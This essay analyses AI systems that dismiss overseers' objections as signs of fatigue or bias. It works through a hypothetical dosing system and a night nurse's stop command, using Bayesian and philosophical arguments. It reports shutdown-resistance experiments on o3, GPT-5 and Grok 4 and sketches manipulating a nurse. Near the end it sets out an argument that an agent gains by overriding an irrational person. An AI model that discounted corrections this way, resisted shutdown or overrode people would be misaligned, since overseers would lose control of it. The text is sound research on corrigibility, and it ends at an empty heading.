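# AI systems that treat human objections as symptoms rather than corrections

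## What it means to treat an objection as a symptom

People correct AI systems by objecting to what the systems do. A rater marks an answer down, a user complains, an operator types a stop command, or the maintainer of a software project rejects a change. These people are overseers, and an objection is any signal from an overseer that an action or answer is wrong. The system can treat an objection as evidence about its own action, but it can also treat it as evidence that the overseer is impaired, meaning biased, upset, worn out or confused. In the second case, it treats the objection more as a symptom than as a correction. Discounting means giving an objection less weight because of what the system believes about the person who made it. A belief here can be any internal estimate, including one that never appears in the system's output.

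In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI system to adjust drug doses overnight. The system is about to raise one patient's dose when the night nurse tells it to stop. She has not yet said why. The system has two facts about her: she is fourteen hours into her shift, and she has raised her voice.

If the system reads her command as a correction, it treats the command as evidence about the dose and becomes less sure that the change was right. A nurse at the bedside may have seen something that is missing from the chart, such as a rash or a second drip. The system leaves the dose at its current level, asks her what she has noticed, and rechecks the order and the latest blood results. If the question is still unresolved, it pages the doctor on call.

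Suppose instead that the system treats the nurse's command as a symptom. It attributes the command to her fourteen hours on her feet, so it doesn't take the command as evidence that the dose is wrong. Its confidence in the change stays the same. It may go ahead at once or wait until she has left the room. It may log the event as operator fatigue and suggest that she take a break. If she starts to shout, it treats the shouting as another sign of strain.

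### The failure defined

An AI system is sometimes right to read an objection as a symptom. It fails when it gives the objection less weight because of a belief about the objector, and either has no independent grounds for that belief or hasn't checked the content of the objection.

The idea of independent grounds comes from the philosophy of disagreement. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen defends a principle called Independence, under which I should not rely on my own reasoning about a question when deciding how far to trust your opinion on it. Otherwise I could always argue that because my view is true and you deny it, you must be wrong and can be ignored. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) describes a more elaborate version of this argument, which he calls the Dogmatic Dismissal Strategy. Someone confident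 in their own answer infers that the other person is mistaken, notes that she lacks neither information nor ability, and attributes the mistake to bias. Ballantyne points out that this works against every opponent, including people who know more. In the hospital case, the reasoning would be that the dose is right and the nurse has the same chart and can read it, so something must be wrong with her.

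The length of the nurse's shift does better on this test than her raised voice. The roster sets her shift, which would be the same length whatever the dose. A long shift shows that she is probably tired, though the system would still need evidence that nurses this tired stop doses wrongly. Her raised voice is much weaker evidence, because a nurse who sees an overdose coming raises her voice too. Anyone who counts it as a sign of impairment has already half assumed that the dose is fine.

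Thomas Kelly objects that Independence seems to make someone who judged the evidence well revise their view as much as someone who judged it badly. Christensen replies that the original evidence still counts, and that the principle governs only how to weigh one further piece of evidence, the disagreement. The same reply applies to machines, so the hospital system can keep its case for the higher dose but has to assess the nurse without relying on it.

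Checking the content of an objection is a separate duty, because impaired people are often right. As Ballantyne defines it, bias brings a risk of error but does not imply that the person has erred. The same is true of fatigue. The nurse's command implies that this change is wrong for this patient tonight. Evidence for or against that claim can come from the order, the patient and the nurse's own account, but not from her roster.

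Sometimes the objector names no error. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) considers an evaluator with an excellent record who warns an AI agent that investigations like its latest one are typically defective. The evaluator identifies no specific mistake, and the warning is misleading in this case. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment but continues to believe its conclusion. One remedy is a veto, which withdraws any conclusion the self-assessment rejects. Another is to reward the agent in training whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree, but this doesn't determine which of the two should change, and the agent could learn to reach agreement by dismissing the warning. If the nurse can say only that something looks wrong, the main evidence about whether she is right is her record with earlier stop commands.

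Whether a system has treated an objection as a symptom depends on how it weighed the objection, regardless of the outcome. If a system dismisses a nurse's objection to a dose because of a hunch about her mood, it has failed even if the dose turns out to be correct.

### Disobedience, disagreement, sycophancy and manipulation

A system can disobey a stop command without any view of the person who gave it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. A prompt telling them to comply cut this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers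 at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. Thorstad concludes that the findings are weak evidence that models resist when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. Nobody in the set-up was tired or angry, and clearer wording mostly solved the problem. A more emphatic command may make the problem worse if the system interprets emphasis as distress.

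Reasoned disagreement addresses the content of the objection. Suppose the pharmacy switched that evening to a weaker solution, so the new volume looks alarmingly large although the amount of drug is modest. The system can show the nurse the label and argue that the dose is safe while the dose stays on hold. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It allows a model to object strongly through legitimate channels, like a conscientious objector, but not to use illegitimate means such as lying or sabotage to continue an action that an appropriate overseer tries to stop.

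Sycophancy is the opposite error, in which the system gives in to a person against the evidence. Because the nurse is upset, a sycophantic hospital system would tell her she is right and cancel a change the patient needs. Like the system that dismisses her for being upset, it decides a question about the patient based on her mood. Obeying the stop command differs from sycophancy because the system can hold the dose and still report truthfully that it thinks the change is correct.

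A manipulative system acts on the overseer to remove an objection or prevent one. It might tell the nurse that the doctor has approved the change when no doctor has, or send her to another ward just before the dose is due. Anthropic's rough test is that influence is suspect if the model would not be comfortable disclosing it, or expects the person to be upset on finding out. Discounting, by contrast, can happen entirely inside the system's calculations. But discounting can lead to manipulation, because a system that has attributed an objection to nerves can treat that as a reason to soothe the objector instead of answering her.

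### How objections reach a system

Many of the objections that shape a language model arrive during training, as ratings. After a model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to link scores to choices, the Bradley-Terry model. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A lead of one point means that A wins about 73 percent of the time, and a lead of three points about 95 percent, so raters will sometimes go against the scores, mostly when the answers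 are close. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) allowed for more error than that. Contractors compared video clips one to two seconds long, typically in three to five seconds, and the researchers assumed a 10 percent chance that a rater answered at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when the better clip is obvious. This assumption already gives ratings slightly less weight, though it treats every rater alike. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists AI feedback and automatic task checks as alternatives to human ratings, and calls the reward model a proxy that should not be mistaken for an absolute measuring device.

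In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine has a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and has to find the behaviour that scores highest. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and looks for the reward function the person seems to be pursuing. In the version that Zeng and colleagues describe, the researcher assumes that people pick better options more often than worse ones, then searches for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. The result depends heavily on what the researcher assumes about human error. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) uses the example of a graduate student who spends long nights finishing a paper. If the machine assumes that people underestimate how long work takes, it infers that the student wanted to finish earlier. If it assumes that people overvalue the short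 term, it may infer that the student enjoys the long nights. Stop commands are behaviour too, so a machine that assumes tired nurses press stop at random will learn nothing about the dose when a tired nurse presses it.

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to let its overseers correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion and gave four requirements. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off; it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers; it must repair broken safety measures or at least report them; and it must remain correctable as it modifies itself or builds other systems. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a shorter version of the core idea, that the agent follows an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Designing such a system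 is difficult. Soares and colleagues proved, for a simple agent with a shutdown button, that if the agent assigns too low a value to shutdown, it gains by accepting some other loss to make the button press less likely, and that if the value is too high, it gains by provoking the press.

They also saw that a machine can learn from complaints and remain incorrigible. Their example is an agent whose goal is to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, but which is unsure what satisfies them. Its programmers suppose that if it does something alarming, they can just tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent does have an incentive to learn, for instance, whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. It uses their dissatisfaction only to choose which drug to give. In other designs, uncertainty can make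 a machine more willing to be turned off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) found that a machine trying to serve a person whose wishes it does not fully know has reason to leave its off switch working, provided that the person is not too irrational. That reason weakens if the machine diagnoses the person as impaired.

### Some objections deserve less weight

Some objections should count for less than others, and a system that could not tell them apart could be misdirected by anyone drunk, malicious or badly confused. Christensen notes that all parties to the debate over disagreement accept that bias, fatigue and intoxication are relevant to how much a dissenting opinion should move us. Ballantyne borrows an example from Christensen in which the man in the next seat at a school music contest insists that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and then turns out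 to be Aksel's father. A listener may give his opinion less weight, for a reason unrelated to how either child played. Ballantyne then adds that the father is a professional contest judge with special training in avoiding bias towards his own students. Being Aksel's father is no longer enough reason to discount his opinion, because a known source of bias supports discounting only where nothing known offsets it. For the nurse, an offsetting factor might be that she has looked after this patient all week, or that a colleague fresh on shift agrees with her.

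Accounts of how people treat one another draw the same distinction. *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (Crichton, Carel and Kidd, 2017) accepts that a known liar lacks credibility for good reason, and reserves the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice about a speaker's group lowers their credibility. An accurate view of someone's weaknesses also does not always count against what they say. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that robots should model how people err, partly because the way a person is irrational carries information about what they want. If the hospital system knew that tired nurses tend to miss problems and seldom invent them, the nurse's fatigue would be a reason to take the stop command more seriously.

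A system needs evidence to justify discounting an objection. To discount the night nurse's, it would need at least two figures it doesn't have: how often nurses this far into a shift stop a correct dose, and how often they stop an incorrect one.

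## One objection with two possible causes

Even with both figures, the hospital system would have trouble determining why the night nurse gave the stop command. The cause could be a bad dose or the nurse's own impairment, and evidence for either changes how likely the other is.

### Explaining away

The University of Toronto's *Explaining away*, a lecture slide that credits the idea to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, uses the example of a house that jumps. A truck may have hit it, or there may have been an earthquake. The two causes are unrelated, so learning of an earthquake normally doesn't change the probability that a truck hit the house. But once the house has jumped, learning of an earthquake makes a truck less likely, because the earthquake already accounts for the jump.

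To apply this to the nurse, the system needs numbers. In this invented example, 1 dose change in 100 is bad, 1 nurse in 10 is impaired at this hour, and neither makes the other more likely. An unimpaired nurse objects to 90 percent of bad changes and 5 percent of good ones. An impaired nurse objects to half of all changes, good or bad.

Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities. Take each possible state of affairs, multiply its prior probability by the probability that it would produce an objection, and divide by the total. It is easiest to follow as a count over 100,000 dose changes:

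| State | Dose changes | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Bad dose, sound nurse | 900 | 810 |
| Good dose, sound nurse | 89,100 | 4,455 |
| Bad dose, impaired nurse | 100 | 50 |
| Good dose, impaired nurse | 9,900 | 4,950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,265 |

Of the 10,265 objections, 860 concern a bad dose and 5,000 come from impaired nurses. A single objection therefore raises the probability of a bad dose from 1 percent to about 8 percent, and the probability that the nurse is impaired from 10 percent to 49 percent.

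Suppose a colleague confirms that the nurse is impaired. Only 50 of the 5,000 objections from impaired nurses concern a bad dose, so the probability that the dose is bad falls back to 1 percent, where it was before she objected. If the colleague instead confirms that she is not impaired, that probability rises to 15 percent. Likewise, if the pharmacy confirms that the dose is bad, the probability that she is impaired drops to 6 percent, lower than before she objected.

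The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an objection indicates that an action is bad. It is the probability of an objection if the action is bad, divided by the probability if the action is good, so a ratio of 1 means that the objection carries no information. The ratio is 18 for a sound nurse and 1 for an impaired one. If the nurse's state is unknown to the system, a 10 percent chance that she is impaired lowers the ratio from 18 to about 9.

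However, confirming one cause can also increase belief in another, as Wellman and Henrion (1993) point out in *Explaining 'explaining away'*. They use the term product synergy for the property that determines whether belief in the other cause rises or falls. The test for it compares two products. The first is the chance of an objection when both conditions hold times the chance when neither does. The second is the chance when only one condition holds times the chance when only the other does. For the nurse, the first product is 0.5 × 0.05 and the second is 0.9 × 0.5. The first is smaller, so impairment explains the objection away.

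Suppose instead that tired nurses miss problems but rarely invent them, and object to 40 percent of bad doses and 1 percent of good ones. The comparison is then 0.4 × 0.05 against 0.9 × 0.01, and the first product is now larger. With these figures, the probability of a bad dose after an objection is 16 percent if the nurse's state is unknown and 29 percent if she is known to be tired. The fact that fatigue makes nurses "less reliable" is therefore not enough to determine whether a system should raise or lower its estimate.

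### Five objections from the same nurse

This example uses the original figures, but the system now proposes the same change five times, and each time the nurse looks at it afresh and objects. The table compares two systems. One tracks all four states in the count above. The other stores only two probabilities, that the dose is bad and that the nurse is impaired, and treats them as unrelated each time it updates.

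| Objections so far | Four states: dose bad | Four states: nurse impaired | Two numbers: dose bad | Two numbers: nurse impaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.97 |

In the system that tracks four states, the belief that the nurse is impaired rises with the first two objections and then falls. A sound nurse who objects once has probably raised a false alarm, since her false alarms outnumber her correct warnings by 4,455 to 810. She would object again only about 18 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an impaired nurse, so a second objection is evidence of impairment. But sound nurses seldom raise two false alarms in a row. If a sound nurse has objected twice, the probability that the dose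 is bad is 77 percent, and the probability that she will object a third time is 70 percent. Because this is higher than the 50 percent for an impaired nurse, each objection from the third on is evidence that she is sound. If she keeps objecting, the system's belief that the dose is bad approaches certainty.

The system with two numbers handles the first objection correctly but then loses the link between the two possible causes. After that objection, there is an 8 percent chance that the dose is bad and a 49 percent chance that the nurse is impaired, but only about half a percent that both are true, because either one alone explains the objection. Multiplying the two stored numbers gives 4 percent. More seriously, the system no longer represents that *if* she is sound, the dose is probably bad. It estimates how often a sound nurse would object from its overall probability that the dose is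 bad, which is low, so that estimate is always lower than the one for an impaired nurse. It therefore treats every objection as further evidence of impairment. Its probability that the dose is bad stalls near 0.34, however many times she objects, because by then it is almost certain that she is impaired and her objections have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

If a hospital cancels any change that is more likely bad than good, it would cancel this one after the nurse's fifth objection under the first system and never under the second. Both systems started from the same assumptions and received the same objections, and neither was biased against her. The repair is small, since the system only needs to store four probabilities instead of two.

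Even the correct calculation depends on two independence assumptions that may be false. The first is that each objection reflects a fresh look at the dose. If the nurse misread the label once and is repeating herself, her five objections provide no more evidence than one, and the probability of a bad dose should stay at 8 percent. The second is that bad doses and impaired nurses are unrelated before any objection is made. On a short-staffed night they may well occur together, because the shortage that wears out the nurse also leads to prescribing errors, and her fatigue would then be some evidence that the dose is bad.

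An objection from a second nurse is stronger evidence than a second objection from the first, because one nurse's impairment doesn't make the other's more likely. If the second nurse also objects, the probability of a bad dose rises to 45 percent, compared with 22 percent when the first nurse objects twice, and the probability that the first nurse is impaired falls from 49 percent to 31. If a third nurse objects too, these probabilities become 88 and 11 percent.

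### Judging people by what they say

Philosophers and psychologists call this problem source reliability. A listener has to decide how far to believe a report while also working out how reliable the reporter is. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) distinguishes two ways to judge a source's reliability. Outcome-based updating compares past reports with what turned out to be true, as when a manufacturer checks pregnancy test results against later births. Belief-based updating compares the report with what the listener already believes. For example, a listener who is told that the earth is flat becomes slightly more inclined to believe it, but trusts the speaker considerably less.

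The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann gave the belief-based method one of its best-known formal versions in 2003. In their model a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one might as well be flipping a coin. Let r be the listener's trust in the source beforehand, h the listener's belief in the thing reported, and a the chance that an unreliable source would report it anyway. After the report, trust becomes

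hr / (hr + (1 − r)a).

Trust falls whenever h is smaller than a, meaning that a reliable source is less likely than an unreliable one to give the report. *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018) gives Bovens and Hartmann's example, in which a is 0.9 and h is 0.3. Trust that starts at 0.5 drops to 0.25 after one report, then recovers as other sources agree.

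In this formula, with h at 0.01, a at 0.5 and r at 0.9, a single stop command cuts the system's trust in the nurse from 90 percent to 15. The fall is steeper than in the earlier calculation because this model doesn't allow a reliable source to make an honest mistake. In both calculations, the surer the system is of its dose, the more an objection lowers its trust in the person who makes it.

This is hard to reconcile with Christensen's Independence principle, though much depends on where h comes from, which Bayes' rule doesn't take into account. If the hospital has audited its dose changes and found 1 in 100 to be bad, the system has grounds that don't depend on tonight's reasoning. If the figure is just the system's confidence in its own calculation, the system is using the disputed answer to discredit the person disputing it.

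Erik Olsson's model, another version of the belief-based method, allows for sources that are worse than random. The listener considers a range of possible reliabilities, from always right to always wrong, and treats a report from a source it believes is usually wrong as evidence for the opposite. A system that believed the nurse was usually wrong would become *more* confident in the dose when she objected.

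Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to test whether such strategies lead to accurate beliefs. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, extended the test to both models. Each simulated agent received ten true-or-false reports from one source and revised its belief and its trust in the source after every report. The researchers varied the source's real accuracy from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five, ran each combination of settings 1,000 times, and compared the results with those of an agent whose trust stayed fixed at about two-thirds. Revising trust made surprisingly little difference to accuracy. Agents that began by mildly trusting a consistent liar never discovered that it was lying, even under Olsson's model, which can represent liars.

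Giving the agents the true base rate of the hypothesis in advance improved their estimates of the source more than their beliefs. When the base rate was extreme, they almost ignored the reports. An AI system that is 99 percent sure of each of its actions works under the same conditions.

Merdes and colleagues also explain what goes wrong in the two-number system. Once a report arrives, hypothesis and reliability become correlated, and an agent that carries the two forward separately gives later reports too much or too little weight. It may even reach different conclusions when the same reports arrive in a different order. They also object to the exact method. An agent can't foresee every report it might receive, so it would have to remember them all and recompute from the start, which they consider unrealistic for actual reasoners. That objection is weaker for a machine with a log and four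 numbers to update, but it would apply again if the machine had to model thousands of users who influence one another.

When agents can talk to each other, the damage can spread. von Sydow and colleagues simulated groups of 50 agents over 50 rounds, with evidence that was correct about two-thirds of the time. Groups that revised their trust became confident of the truth sooner on average, but some split into lasting camps. This happened because agents came to treat the other side's reports as evidence for their own view, though none had any motive to do so. The researchers say they did not fully agree on how to interpret the results.

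People seem to reason in much the same way. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 131 people, recruited largely through a Swedish university, to rate a speaker's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading something the speaker had said. The speaker might be a nurse specialist or a drug addict, and might recommend either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough. Expected claims raised the rating by 0.45 points on average, and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12. When the study was repeated with 79 online workers, expected claims raised the rating by 0.51, but unexpected ones lowered it by only 0.2, which was too small and uncertain to count as an effect. A parallel group of online workers had also found the unexpected claims more convincing to begin with than their Swedish counterparts did,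 which may partly explain the smaller drop.

In a further experiment, 416 people read nothing about reliability. They read that the speaker had made either an expected or an unexpected claim, and then judged a neutral one, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. They found the neutral claim 0.64 points less convincing after an unexpected claim than after an expected one, although nobody had shown the speaker to be wrong about anything. A person who raises one surprising objection may therefore be less convincing when raising the next, even before anyone has checked the first.

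Agreement from others can restore that credit. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) reports two experiments with 100 people each. Participants read that an economist was certain the British stock market would crash within six months, which they had considered unlikely. They raised their estimate of a crash and lowered their trust in the economist. When two more economists made the same forecast, trust in the first went back up, although he or she had said nothing new. It dropped again when participants learned that all three had gone to the same school, even if they didn't know whether the school was any good. Similarly, agreement among three nurses should restore less trust if they all object because they read the same faulty monitor.

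### When every objection confirms the diagnosis

The calculation for the night nurse assumes that an impaired nurse objects half the time. Her repeated objections eventually count as evidence that she isn't impaired, because someone who objects at random would sometimes let the change through, and she never does. Suppose the system instead adopts a stronger diagnosis, that she would object whatever it did. The probability of an objection from an impaired nurse is then 1.

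Over five objections, the system's estimate that the nurse is impaired rises to 0.66, 0.91, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.95, and it never falls. Its estimate that the dose is bad rises to just under 0.08 after the second objection, then declines to 0.06 after the fifth and eventually to the 0.01 it started from. Even a sound nurse misses a bad dose one time in ten, so nothing the nurse says can fit "bad dose" as well as it fits "objects to everything". After the second objection, each further objection therefore lowers the system's estimate that the dose is bad, even if the system tracks all four states correctly.

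Sigmund Freud dealt with a human version of this in *Constructions in Analysis*, a 1937 paper about how much weight an analyst should give to a patient's "yes" or "no". He begins with a critic who accuses analysts of playing "heads I win, tails you lose", because they take a patient's agreement as confirming an interpretation and dismiss disagreement as resistance, a defence against an unwelcome truth. *Konstruktionen in der Analyse* (2021), a commentary in French and German, adds from clinical experience that this critic may well be the patient.

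Freud's answer is better than the slogan suggests. He doesn't accept a "yes" at face value either, because patients may agree in order to avoid going deeper. A "no" may come from resistance, but he thinks the only safe way to read it is as a sign that the interpretation is incomplete. He looks for indirect support, such as new memories that fit the interpretation and extend it, and treats the interpretation as a conjecture until he finds such support. If the interpretation is wrong, he says, the patient is unmoved.

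But he leaves the analyst to decide which memories fit. He also accepts that a correct interpretation makes some patients' symptoms worse. An analyst who agrees can count improvement, deterioration and angry denial as evidence for the same interpretation.

Karl Popper complained in his 1963 book *Conjectures and Refutations* that he could imagine no behaviour that would count against theories like the psychologist Alfred Adler's, so their constant confirmation meant little to him. As a young man in Vienna, he had described a child's case to Adler, who immediately attributed it to feelings of inferiority without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that with this new case it was presumably a thousand-and-one-fold. He also noticed that followers of Freud explained people's rejection of psychoanalysis as the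 result of repressions still in need of treatment.

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disputed Popper's verdict on Freud. He argued that Freud's theories do make claims that evidence could refute, and that Popper had misidentified what was wrong with them. If Grünbaum is right, the problem is more in how people use a theory than in the theory itself.

In 2011 the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman distinguished two ways in which a set of beliefs escapes criticism. An immunizing strategy is an argument brought in from outside to protect the beliefs, while an epistemic defence mechanism is part of the beliefs' own structure. They found the same few patterns across different fields. An AI system could have either problem. If the blood results support the nurse and the system then suggests that the laboratory was tired as well, it is using an immunizing strategy. If its model of people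 assigns a probability of 1 to objections from anyone it has classed as difficult, it has an epistemic defence mechanism that was in place before the nurse spoke. Someone reading the system's explanations might then never find a bad argument.

Such diagnoses can be defended because resistance is sometimes real. People deny drinking problems, and some patients refuse every dose for reasons unrelated to the dose. If one nurse in ten objected to everything, it would be correct to ignore her objections, and a system that could not make that diagnosis would be misled by her every night.

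A real diagnosis, unlike a self-sealing one, can be contradicted by evidence. By the rules of probability, if an objection makes impairment more likely, the absence of an objection must make it less likely. The claim "She would object whatever I did" is easy to disprove, because one change she accepts is enough. The system may already have that evidence if it records the changes nurses accept as well as the ones they stop. If she approved three other dose changes earlier in the shift, the claim is false. On the milder assumption that impaired nurses object half the time, those three approvals would have cut the probability that she was impaired from 10 percent to under 2 percent before she told the system to stop.

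## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a preference from a bias

The doses that the nurse approved earlier in her shift rule out one diagnosis, that she objects to everything. A longer record would rule out more, but no record of her behaviour is enough on its own to establish both what she wants and where her judgement goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their result holds even for an imaginary machine that knows exactly what a person would do in every possible situation, which is more than any real system will know.

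### Two unknowns behind every action

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants by giving every action in every situation a score from −1 to 1. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. The machine has only the behaviour to work from, and must find a planner and a reward function that together produce it. Many different pairs do, just as many pairs of numbers add up to 10.

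Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line. For any behaviour the machine has seen, some planner produces exactly that behaviour no matter what the person wants, so the machine can pair that planner with any reward function.

The table shows how this applies to the night nurse's stop command. The last three rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. They fit her behaviour perfectly, but we can learn nothing about her from them.

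| Reading | What the nurse wants | How she decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Bad dose changes stopped, and this one looks bad to her | She usually picks the action that gets her what she wants |
| Sign-flipped | The exact opposite, so she wants this change to go on | She usually picks the action that defeats what she wants |
| Indifferent | Nothing, since every outcome scores 0 | She does what she does, whatever she wants |
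| Greedy | To do exactly what she does at each moment, which scores 1 | She always picks the highest-scoring action |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid exactly what she does at each moment, which scores −1 | She always picks the lowest-scoring action |

All five readings predict the same stop command and the same behaviour on every other night. On the sign-flipped reading, she wants the change to continue and is failing to say so. Asking her doesn't help, because her answer is one more action to interpret. If she confirms that she wants it to stop, or unplugs the pump, on this reading she has again failed to express what she wants.

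Inverse reinforcement learning is known to have more than one answer. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it ill-posed for this reason, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes how much remains ambiguous even when the machine knows how the person plans. Much of this ambiguity is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Some of the rest disappears if the machine can watch a fully rational person in enough different environments.

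Irrationality of an unknown kind is worse, because more observation may not help and the competing explanations of the behaviour can imply opposite actions. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, at least one reward function consistent with everything it has seen would rate its actions poorly. Under that reward function, the machine falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

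### Why the simplest explanation does not win

The sign-flipped reading looks contrived, and the usual way to reject a contrived explanation is Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for the nurse's behaviour is 1,000 bits long and a short extra instruction adds 10 bits.

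Any pair that fits her behaviour becomes a program for that behaviour with one short added instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. No pair can be shorter than about 990 bits, because the resulting program for her behaviour would then be shorter than the shortest possible one. Each degenerate pair can be written as the program for her behaviour plus a short instruction, which takes at most 1,010 bits. The degenerate pairs are therefore within about 20 bits of the simplest possible explanation.

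Two minus signs turn the ordinary reading into the sign-flipped one, one in front of the reward function and one that makes the planner reverse it. Two more turn it back, so the two readings are almost equally complex. A small difference could still matter, because under the standard simplicity rule each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, and a 10-bit difference would make the shorter reading about 1,000 times as probable. But the theorem doesn't establish which reading is shorter.

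Armstrong and Mindermann prove outright that the pairs fit the behaviour, but they prove the claims about complexity only for a "reasonable" programming language, one that can express the extra instructions briefly. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and someone could design a language in which the true account of human beings is the single character 0. They also extend the result to complexity measures that count a program's running time, but only sketch that proof.

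"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" conjectures, but does not prove, that a realistic account of a person is longer than the degenerate ones. It gives informal arguments for this. A realistic account has to say how strong each bias is and explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as irrational, though cultures disagree about this and individuals change their minds. And people have looked for a simple recipe for thousands of years without finding one. Even if the conjecture is false, the stop command is ambiguous, because the sign-flipped reading is still about as simple as the ordinary one.

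### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these. They see this as a case of David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. People must already share many such assumptions, since they judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree.

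For example, the system could assume that a nurse who says "stop" usually wants the action to stop. This rules out the reading in which she wants the opposite of what she says, but the system can still conclude that she is wrong about the dose. The earlier calculations for the night nurse depended on assumptions of this kind. A hospital could measure how often she objects to good changes by having the pharmacy check every change, but those objections count as errors only if she is trying to protect the patient.

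Evidence about a person's internal reasoning might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If we could read her thinking as a computer program, we might see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence, but we would first have to know which parts of the program represented each.

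A language model trained on human writing will usually understand "stop" as people do. That doesn't refute the theorem, because the model has adopted people's shared assumptions rather than derived them from behaviour. It may also have adopted their assumptions about whose objections to ignore.

### The gain from overriding an irrational person

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider how a machine would act on what it infers. Their agent chooses once, before the person acts, whether to leave her alone or override her so that she flawlessly pursues a goal the agent has picked. Overriding covers everything from propaganda to drugs and brain surgery. The agent judges the result by what it believes she wants.

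Suppose that pursuing her real goals flawlessly would be worth 10, and that her mistakes reduce this to 8. If the agent overrides her and makes her pursue those goals flawlessly, it gains 2 compared with leaving her alone, and it would gain more if it thought her less rational. This step is proved, because the model defines an irrational person as one whose own decisions score below the best possible.

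For a fully rational person that gain disappears, and the rest of the argument is informal. The agent might assign a 1 percent chance that whatever goal it instils becomes what she truly wants. It could then instil a goal that is very easy to satisfy. If that goal scores 100, and her original goals still score 9.5 while she pursues it, overriding her is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4. Leaving her alone is worth 10. Armstrong and Mindermann think it very plausible that such goals exist. They compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a huge reward outweighs its tiny probability.

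The model makes overriding a person look better than it is. In the model, overriding has no downside for the agent and never goes wrong, and the person's self-determination has no value of its own, which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge as a gap. Smitha Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot serving someone's preferences should not blindly obey her if she is irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as the darker side of that argument. Their result works against the incentive to defer to a person who knows her own wishes best.

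The agent's gain from overriding a person also depends on how it has divided her behaviour into wants and mistakes. On the greedy reading, the nurse never makes a mistake, so the agent gains nothing by overriding her. On the sign-flipped reading, nearly everything she does defeats her own wishes, so the gain is close to its maximum. The agent could switch from one reading to the other without seeing her do anything new.

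### Learning the preference and the bias together

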